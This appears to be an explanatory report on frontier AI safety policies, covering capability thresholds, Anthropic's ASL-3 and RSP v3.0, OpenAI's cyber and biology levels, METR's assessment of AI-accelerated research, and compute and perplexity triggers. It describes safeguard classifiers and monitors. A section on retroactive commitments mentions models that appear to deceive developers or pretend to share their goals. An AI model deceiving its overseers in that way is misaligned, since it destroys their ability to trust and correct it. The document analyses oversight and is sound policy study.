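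### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was far enough below the biology threshold to need only Anthropic's ordinary protections, ASL-2. But it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold soon. The company then decided to give its next top model the ASL-3 protections whether or not tests showed a need for them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

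Claude Opus 4 came out with those protections about three months later. That is quick, but Anthropic had been working towards ASL-3 since 2023. The model's main defence against misuse is a set of classifiers, separate language models that scan users' requests and its answers and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons.

In the system card, Anthropic describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Anthropic had estimated that the risk would stay acceptable if people with Claude scored up to 2.8 times as high as the control group, and that scores five or more times as high would mean significant added danger. Anthropic ran the same tests on Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model.

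| Test | Result that counts as reassuring | Result that counts as dangerous | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon plan, score relative to control group | 2.8 times or less | 5 times or more | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| First long virology task | Below 50% | Above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Second long virology task | Below 50% | Above 80% | 63.5% | 72% |
| Questions answered better than experts | No separate level | More than 80% of 33 | 17 | 17 |

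Opus 4 was within the acceptable range in the trial, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was sensible with groups this small. The control group averaged 25 percent, plus or minus 13 points, and an average of 22.5 percent would have raised the ratio to 2.8.

The rest of the evidence was mixed. Opus 4 passed the danger level on one virology task, and some outside experts said it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested. But it did slightly worse than older Claude models on the knowledge questions, and everyone in the weapon-plan trial made critical mistakes. Anthropic concluded that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes this statement, then asks how the company reached it.

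Both of Sonnet 4's virology scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation. The company then cleared it without the stricter safeguards because the outside experts found it similar to its predecessor and the trial showed a smaller effect. Opus 4 got those safeguards even though its trial result was reassuring. Both decisions are defensible on the evidence as a whole, but nobody could have predicted them from the published levels.

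Anthropic also decided that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the next standard up. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that in 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and that its May 2025 policy contained no public definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. The system card describes the ability Anthropic tested for, which was substantial help to experts developing novel weapons, but not the safeguards that such an ability would require. Nobody could start building those safeguards without a description of them.

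Anthropic called its use of ASL-3 provisional and said it might return to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the model didn't need ASL-3. It was still unsure in February 2026. By then its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high.

### ChatGPT agent and Google's alerts

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. According to the system card, *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI treated the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

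ChatGPT agent was no better than earlier models on 350 virology questions, and it scored below the median expert at correcting faulty laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found a clearer gain on ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. ChatGPT agent answered four of them, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. It did worse than o3 on two other sets of questions, but those scores probably understate what it could do, because during those tests the product had apparently changed and was answering after about 15 seconds of thought instead of working through a long series of searches.

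Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and other people with laboratory experience, but they also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI argued that it should act because small gains had added up. Its previous models had already been on the cusp of "High", and each new one added only a little, so a company that compared each model only with the last might never see a step large enough to act on. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without the extra protections.

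*ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, notes that OpenAI's case for safety depended on its safeguards for the first time. Until then, the company could say that its models were not capable enough to be dangerous, so the quality of its safeguards now matters much more. The post also complains that OpenAI's "High" security standard is too vague for outsiders to check any claim that the company met it.

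Google set alert thresholds below its critical levels. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for hacking and that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It did not conclude that either model had reached the critical level. After the hacking alert, Google planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, already had safeguards running when they announced that they could not rule a capability out.

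### Hacking, from High to Critical

The same thing happened with hacking, but faster. In November 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below "High" but expected its models to reach that level soon. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* announced the company's first model with "High" safeguards for hacking, again without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. A month later, the company extended such safeguards to a general-purpose model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

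The next level, "Critical", applies to a model that can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without human guidance at each step. OpenAI had placed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, below this level, according to IT Brief New Zealand. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that, based on several days of testing Astra and on expert assessments, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out "Critical". OpenAI announced this the next day and applied its stricter rules to work on Astra.

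The more definite finding came 25 days later, on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that further evaluations had convinced the company that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI then planned to release the model but restrict its most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If OpenAI had waited for this finding before acting, its staff could have used Astra under the weaker rules for more than three extra weeks.

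Six months passed between the first suspicion of "High" and the first suspicion of "Critical". The developer in the worked example needs 4.75 months after a warning to get safeguards working, or up to 7.75 months after its last reassuring test. A developer on that schedule that used "High" as the warning for "Critical" would therefore have had safeguards ready in time only if it had noticed "High" promptly.

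OpenAI also paused training of new models for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Fortune (2026). This pause responded to an incident rather than a capability finding. Incidents are easier to recognise than capabilities, but by the time one occurs, some of the harm has already happened.

### Acting on doubt

If-then commitments originally called for a developer to act when it found that a model had a dangerous capability, but in these cases the developers acted because they could not show that a model lacked one.

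The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on weak evidence may impose useless or harmful measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, the danger may arrive before any protection does. Requiring a developer to rule a danger out settles the dilemma in favour of acting early, at least for safeguards the developer already has.

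METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Suppose the danger begins at 40-hour tasks and later measurements are equally uncertain. A developer that acts when it can't rule the danger out will act when the estimate reaches about 7 hours, because the top of the interval, 5.5 times the estimate, is then at 40. A developer that waits for proof will act when the estimate reaches 96 hours, because only then is the bottom of the interval at 40. If the estimate doubles every four months, the first developer will act almost 15 months earlier.

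The rule therefore provides a safety margin that widens as the tests get less precise. It also gives developers a reason to improve their tests, since a company that can't show that its model is safe has to pay for safeguards. But the rule covers only the uncertainty that developers know about. They usually don't notice weak elicitation, so a developer with a badly elicited model may feel quite sure that it has ruled out the danger. The sevenfold understatement that AISI found at small budgets would by itself exceed the 5.5 that the interval provides.

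Developers also decide how much uncertainty to accept. No test can exclude every possibility, so "cannot rule out" means that the developer thinks there is still too large a chance that the model has the capability. None of the companies has published a figure for the highest chance it would accept. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TIME, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, that the company was concerned with whether it could rule out the model helping a novice terrorist. Another company following the same rule could feel slightly more confident about the same results and release the model without safeguards.

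Some of the burden of these safeguards falls on users. Anthropic concedes its classifiers will inevitably block some legitimate requests, and that running them takes extra computing. It expects this to affect only a narrow range of traffic, but much of that traffic will come from biologists, whose ordinary questions look most like dangerous ones. Organisations that pass a check can get exemptions from some of the blocks. For hacking, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that its monitors send suspicious traffic to the older GPT-5.2, so a security researcher flagged by mistake gets a weaker model. OpenAI also expects the affected share of traffic to be very small. These burdens seem acceptable for a danger of this size, although the companies made the estimates themselves.

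A bigger weakness is that the rule stops distinguishing between models. OpenAI classified GPT-5's reasoning model as "High" in biology in August 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-5* justifies this in almost the same words as the system card for ChatGPT agent. By February 2026, the company wrote simply that it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in biology like its other recent models. Once developers can't clear any new model, one that barely raises doubt gets the same label as one that could coach a novice through every step, and developers need the next threshold to tell them apart.

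It will likely be just as hard to tell whether a model has crossed the next threshold. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.5 at ASL-3 in November 2025, and *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on LessWrong, reports that the company called this a non-trivial decision. Anthropic expected to treat later models as if they needed ASL-4 for their ability to act autonomously. The company could act on doubt at ASL-3 because the safeguards existed, but doing so is much harder when nobody knows how to build the safeguards.

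### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0

Anthropic addressed this problem on 24 February 2026 by weakening its promise to pause when safeguards were not ready. The new policy, v3.0, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic gives three reasons. First, it found thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. It had hoped that reaching one would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty weakened the case. Even a laboratory trial it supported did not resolve that uncertainty. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and federal action on safety had barely begun. Third, a single company may be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that security against the top-priority operations of the most capable states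 is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community.

These reasons rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how far behind the rivals are and on whether the careful company's research does more good than its pause would. The argument also gives every leading company a reason to continue.

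Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ most clearly from its own plans on novel biological weapons. It recommends that the industry adopt safeguards, probably including RAND's level 4 security, that would hold against well-resourced groups. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats. For simpler chemical and biological weapons, it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections.

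The promise to delay survives in an appendix, for models able to speed up AI research greatly, and only in two situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Delay until its own safeguards match theirs |
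| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Neither promise of delay covers what may well be the most common situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Both promises also depend on facts about other companies' unreleased models and safeguards, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. The "if" used to depend on detecting one capability in Anthropic's own model. It now also depends on detecting what its rivals have, which is harder.

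In exchange, Anthropic publishes more. Its Risk Reports must state when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models make the added risk look small. If that comparison is a major part of a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the report. Anthropic also sets public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress, but does not treat the goals as hard commitments. It had revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

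Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected people to be upset about losing what looked like a binding promise. But he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had said explicitly that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. His account of the text is fair, and it supports the critics' main complaint. A promise that the company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep gives the public little protection in the situation where they wanted it. In Anthropic's favour, it announced the retreat openly and before reaching the higher levels. It says it could instead have defined ASL-4 so loosely that compliance would have been easy.

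### Was the conditional approach a mistake?

The new policy revived an older disagreement among people worried about AI. In 2023, some wanted to press governments to slow development directly. Others thought that officials and company staff were not yet convinced of the danger but would agree to act if certain capabilities appeared. Critics now say that most of the field's money and talent went into the second approach, and that it failed. In their view, no government adopted real if-then rules, nobody produced clear tests for the capabilities that would trigger them, and the few companies that tried came to regret it. They think the effort should have gone into warning policymakers plainly about the risk of human extinction, and into measures that take effect immediately, such as legal liability for harm, moratoriums on data centres or taxes on AI chips.

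Defenders reply that there has been even less appetite for slowing AI down. California's SB 53 and the EU code both borrow from the practice of testing for dangers and adding matching safeguards, and companies have changed their behaviour. Defenders also argue that a global pause in 2023 would have been premature because models were then too weak to cause a catastrophe. In their view, a pause would have prevented almost no catastrophic risk and lost years of useful safety research and experience.

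The critics answer that they wanted steady pressure that would slow development a little at first and make a later pause easier, not a single sudden pause in 2023. The remaining disagreement is political, about whether conditional promises built support for stronger measures or gave officials a reason to wait. The available evidence can't settle it, since nobody knows what the same people would have achieved by lobbying for liability or chip taxes. The claim about wasted talent is also shaky, since one critic who first described most of Anthropic's safety work as organised around its policy later lowered the figure to between 15 and 20 percent.

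Events since February have weakened the claim that companies never carry out the "then" part of their commitments. OpenAI paused some work on Astra because its policy required safeguards that weren't ready. The pause was partial and the company decided on it alone, so it doesn't show that a company would keep to its policy through a long and costly delay. But the "High" and ASL-3 safeguards were also in place when the doubts about capabilities arose, and they might not have been without the policies. The critics have a stronger case about the law, because SB 53 still sets no standard that a model must meet before release.

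### Commitments people would have made in 2020

Another proposal is for developers to make retroactive commitments, which means keeping the promises a sensible person would have written some years ago. Its supporters suspect that standards slip as people get used to capable models. In 2020, for instance, a sensible person might have wanted a pause if an AI system appeared to deceive its developers or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done things that at least resemble this. Nobody knows which safeguards would be adequate, so supporters want development to stop until safety researchers agree on some and companies have put them in place. They would act on the appearance of danger, even if it were unclear whether a model had strictly met the old condition.

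Companies have noticed the same problem in their own testing. Anthropic declined to treat one set of biology questions as strong evidence that Opus 4 was below ASL-4, partly because gradual changes in the scores could hide the crossing of an important threshold. OpenAI was also responding to this problem when it argued that small gains had added up in ChatGPT agent. Testing against a standard set in the past helps because the standard doesn't change with each new model.

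Nobody wrote these promises down, so people can choose today which ones to say they made, and they will tend to choose those whose limits models have already passed. Earlier judgements can also be mistaken. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help as a reason for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned this into a checkpoint that leads only to more testing and faster preparation, because it no longer believed that the ability, at the level first set, required ASL-3 safeguards. That may have been a sound correction or an example of the slippage that worries the proposal's supporters. Outsiders could judge better if a company that loosened a threshold had to publish the evidence that changed its mind and have it independently reviewed before the change took effect.

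## Why is AI-accelerated research hard to catch at its threshold?

Frontier safety policies also set a threshold for AI that speeds up the development of better AI. Unlike the thresholds for biology and hacking, which concern what one model can do, this one concerns the pace of a company's whole research effort. To know whether it has reached the threshold, a developer must compare how fast its models are improving with how fast they would have improved without AI's help, and it can only estimate both. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had reached its own version of this threshold, seven weeks after it reported in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card that it had found no sustained doubling of pace.

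### How Anthropic and OpenAI define the threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the relevant part of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic reaches the threshold if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it doesn't think is close. It would also reach the threshold if it were to "observe or expect" two years of progress in one.

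To judge whether the pace of progress has doubled, Anthropic compares it with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest progress it has seen over an extended period without such help. A doubling counts only if automation, rather than more staff or computing, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, though not necessarily all. The trend must also seem likely to speed progress up further if it continues.

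OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement uses a factor of five:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, "Critical" |
|---|---|---|
| Required speed-up | 2 times | 5 times |
| What must speed up | Overall progress in capabilities | A "generational improvement" in models |
| How long it must last | Long enough to look likely to continue and grow | "Several months" |
| Other way to reach the level | A model that could replace all research staff | An AI agent that does research better than the best humans |
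| Does a forecast of the speed-up count? | Yes | No |

OpenAI doesn't define "generational improvement", explain how to compare one release with another, or specify how many months "several" means. Its critics add that even the better-measured trends are uncertain. One estimate of how fast pre-training becomes more efficient has an interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the upper end is about three times the lower.

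### Leading and lagging indicators

Lagging indicators, mainly test scores, show an acceleration after it has happened. Researchers use AI to find a better training method, the company trains a model with it, and testers measure the result. Analysts then need several such models before they can tell a steeper trend from one good release. Leading indicators measure the research work itself, for example how much code staff write or how much research they hand over to AI, so they can change before any better model exists.

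In the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. Zinner compared versions of the prospectus and found that, a week later, the company added that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards.

Leading indicators give an earlier signal, but it is hard to tell how much acceleration they reflect. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output under every economic model he used. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. If AI writes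 longer code for the same job, his estimate is too high.

Staff estimates of their own productivity vary even more. People METR (2026) surveyed in the spring reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR saw reasons to doubt even those figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model in October said they were about 12 times as productive. That was double the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these answers, which came from informal Slack polls, very weak evidence.

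Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a way to check such numbers. If the gain were fourfold, Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all its AI tools in exchange for every technical employee doing four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The writer thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

A large speedup on one task also produces a smaller speedup in overall progress. If a researcher spends half her time coding and AI does that part ten times as fast, she finishes the same work only 1.8 times as fast. Her experiments still need computing power, and each new improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. For these reasons, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a marked acceleration of the company's overall progress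 would be surprising. A developer can therefore tell from an eightfold rise in code that something has changed, but not whether progress has become 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

### Why a sustained speed-up triggers late

A developer that requires an acceleration to last before it counts avoids some false alarms, because an unusually large training run can raise scores once without changing the pace afterwards. Epoch AI had trouble telling a one-off jump from a lasting acceleration when it examined whether overall AI progress had sped up since 2023. Three of its four measures showed an acceleration. In the best fit, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. But several other curves also fitted each measure well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely.

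A developer that measures the average pace of research over the past twelve months will detect an acceleration late. Suppose AI keeps making research faster, so that the pace doubles every year. When the twelve-month average reaches twice the baseline, the current pace is already about 2.8 times the baseline, and it passed twice the baseline almost six months earlier. In those six months, the developer makes as much progress as it used to make in thirteen. An ability that doubled every four months at the baseline pace would grow about tenfold in that time.

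Critics argue that OpenAI would detect its "Critical" level too late. One condition for that level is that AI progress runs at five times the normal pace for "several months." If that means six months, and the pace jumps straight from normal to fivefold, OpenAI will have made two and a half years of ordinary progress before it meets the condition. A gradual climb would add more. The critics also think the leading indicator, a model that does research better than the best humans, would come too late for a warning to help. OpenAI has said it wants to build an AI researcher by March 2028, so meeting this indicator would mostly mean that its own project had succeeded.

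OpenAI's policy has a lower "High" level for self-improvement, so "Critical" doesn't have to be the first warning. A fivefold speed-up would also be much easier to recognise than a twofold one, which current measurements can't reliably distinguish from a modest gain or none. These points support using "Critical" as a last line of defence, but only if OpenAI recognises "High" in time and has strong safeguards ready by then.

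The critics would prefer OpenAI to halt when an independent body judges that a model's 50 percent time horizon on METR's tests has passed two months. That horizon can be measured on a new model before anyone has spent months using it for research. But two months is about 350 hours of work, and METR's measurements became unreliable at 16 hours in 2026. Such a trigger might be workable only with the longer tasks METR added in November.

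### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment is the closest look outsiders have had at this threshold. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Zvi, a blogger who quotes their report at length, they could see information including test scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic improvements, training compute, staff numbers, code volumes and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on agreed topics, which excluded the most sensitive ones. Anthropic declined to supply relevant information in a few cases.

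The main result METR could publish is the 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's own index of test scores. Based on everything it saw, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR's staff disagreed among themselves.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, it would be about 1.2 times the old one without AI. The 80 percent figure is a judgement, because nobody can observe Anthropic working without AI. The speed-up began around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours, which is consistent with AI being a cause, but METR thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

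The strongest objection Rodriguez found came from Toby Ord, a philosopher. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, Ord estimates a speed-up of only about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores weren't METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. METR had also repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, tests and models, and almost every version gave a figure near two. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tried to cast doubt on the result using public data but ended up convinced by it.

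Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other developers' models than with its own earlier ones. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up, or might have tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals had. If it was catching up, part of the acceleration may fade once it has caught up.

Ord's objection is hard to settle because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the removal leaves the public relying on one organisation's judgement, which METR said was far from ideal. Researchers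 at both organisations were also very unsure how to fit the evidence together.

### Had Anthropic reached its threshold?

The estimates changed several times in about three months:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public Risk Report | Speed-up of less than 2 |
| August | Private version of the same report | Just below 2, possibly above |
| 22 September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5, no sustained doubling |
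| By 5 November | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 2, perhaps 1.3 or 3 |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, but the judgement is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic's amended prospectus | Threshold met, based on expected progress |

METR's figure was higher than the Haiku card's partly because it included newer, unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. People who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. An outsider would therefore have noticed the acceleration later than Anthropic did.

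Anthropic's public report in August gave the speed-up only as "less than 2", so readers could not tell how close the company was to two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the speed-up just under two and called it plausible that the company had exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better. Anthropic may have chosen its wording because it considered its estimate more likely too high than too low.

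METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The summary of METR's October assessment gives a pace but no verdict on Anthropic's policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR, speaking for herself, concluded from the report and the policy together that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

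A speed-up of 1.9 or 2 in METR's assessment doesn't by itself show whether the threshold has been reached, because METR and Anthropic's policy use different baselines. METR compared the current pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, and warned that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. The policy also calls for a comparison with the fastest extended progress made without AI. If that progress was a fifth faster than METR's baseline, a speed-up of 1.9 falls to about 1.6. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further and that the index had sometimes understated real-world effects.

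Anthropic could have treated the threshold as reached once it could no longer rule that out, as it did for biological weapons. METR's estimate of 1.9 has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, or about 0.8 to 1.5 times the estimate. If Anthropic's own estimates were about as uncertain, it could not rule out a doubling once its estimate reached about 1.4, but would not have proof of one until about 2.5. The Opus 5.5 card already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, so under this rule Anthropic would have treated the threshold as reached in September at the latest.

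In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR found the report's staff survey too weak to show much about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. The report's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

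On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold under the "expect" half of its definition. It relied on a forecast of how good later models would be and how fast the company would advance, not on its observations of the models it already had. Acting on a forecast meant it didn't have to wait for lagging indicators, but outsiders have even less to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and the forecasts that METR saw are among the redacted evidence.

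McCandlish had promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy. By 12 November Zinner had found no separate announcement of the decision, so the public had learned of it from a document written for investors. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications", so the "then" part of its commitment remained under discussion even though the "if" part was settled, at least on the company's own forecast.

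### What a late finding does to the other thresholds

When AI speeds up research, every other dangerous ability can arrive sooner. The buffer of 3.8 in the worked example covers 7.75 months at a four-month doubling time. If progress doubles in speed and the developer doesn't notice, that buffer lasts less than four months, and the safeguards for biology or hacking arrive almost four months late. At OpenAI's fivefold level, the buffer would last about seven weeks. To have safeguards ready in time at that speed, the developer would need a buffer of more than 800, so the warning for a forty-hour threshold would have to come when models could do three-minute tasks.

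This assumes that safeguards take as long as before. If AI also made testing, decisions and security work twice as fast, the buffer would still be wide enough. Some of that work, such as finding flaws in software, probably will speed up. But laboratory trials with volunteers, hiring and negotiations with governments depend on people and would still take months. A developer could slow its research to match. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should pace their progress so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Anthropic has since adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

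Acceleration could also make the other thresholds harder to detect. Anthropic warned investors that, as Claude takes over more of its work, parts of that work may become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control". The company's policy for this stage is to record all critical AI development activity and have AI search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. If Anthropic recognises the acceleration late, some of the research behind its next models will have been done without that monitoring.

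## Can the trigger be something easier to observe than a capability?

METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI had sped up the company's research, and its answer still ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. A rule could avoid such judgements by using a simpler trigger. Lawmakers already use the amount of computation that went into training a model as one. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text, and Anthropic introduced a fixed wait before it uses a new model for some kinds of work.

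| Trigger | What it measures | Who can check it | When the developer knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic done during training | The developer, and anyone who can see its chips or bills | Before training starts |
| Prediction score | How well a model predicts text kept out of its training | Anyone with access to the model and the test text | During the first stage of training |
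| Waiting period | Days since training ended | Anyone who can see how staff use the model | On the day training ends |

### Training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

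A developer with 10,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, would reach the European line in about 12 days and the American one in just under four months. Since the developer has to reserve the machines in advance, it knows before training starts whether it will cross a line. The company that owns the data centre can make much the same calculation. Nobody has to elicit the model's capabilities, and the model cannot influence the result by recognising a test.

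A compute trigger can miss capable models because compute is only loosely tied to ability. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, though GPT-5 is more capable. A threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5. Reinforcement learning explains much of this, because it improves a model while adding little to its total training compute.

Better algorithms also make any fixed compute threshold less strict over time. Pre-training efficiency is estimated to double every 4.5 to 14.3 months, so a developer could match a two-year-old model using between about a third and a fortieth of the computation. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but the estimate is too uncertain to show how far.

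Changes made after training add very little to a model's compute total. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who removed the safety training from an open model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for under $200 of computing. The modified copy is more dangerous than the original, but that is far too little computing to bring a model over any compute threshold.

Toh and Jain conclude that training compute should set a minimum level of control over access to a model, never a maximum. In their scheme, regulators would also look at benchmark scores, tests for dangerous capabilities, how autonomously a system acts and where people use it. The strictest result on any measure, including compute, would decide how tightly to control access, so a small training run could not exempt a model from stricter rules.

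The European threshold works somewhat like this. A developer that crosses it must assess and reduce its model's risks, so the threshold determines who has to look for dangerous capabilities but doesn't detect them. A developer below it may not have to look.

### What a prediction score measures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict a very large body of data. He therefore wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts.

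Suppose a model reads a sentence one word at a time and, before each word, assigns probabilities to what might come next. It gives the three words that actually follow probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplied together, these make 1/64, and the cube root of 1/64 is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that average, 4. The model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is

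perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N)

Models predict tokens rather than whole words. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which is about 1.39 in this example, and a lower value is better. The company measures it on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

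The table lists the scores from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* and the average probability each implies for the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Abilities that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
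| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki says nobody could have been sure in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more "transformative" abilities in the last range, and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them. A perplexity limit could protect people against these, because it applies whether or not anyone has thought to test for them. The score also involves little elicitation, because testers don't have to find the right prompt or build good agent software, and the test gives a model no task to complete or refuse.

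### OpenAI's proposed limits

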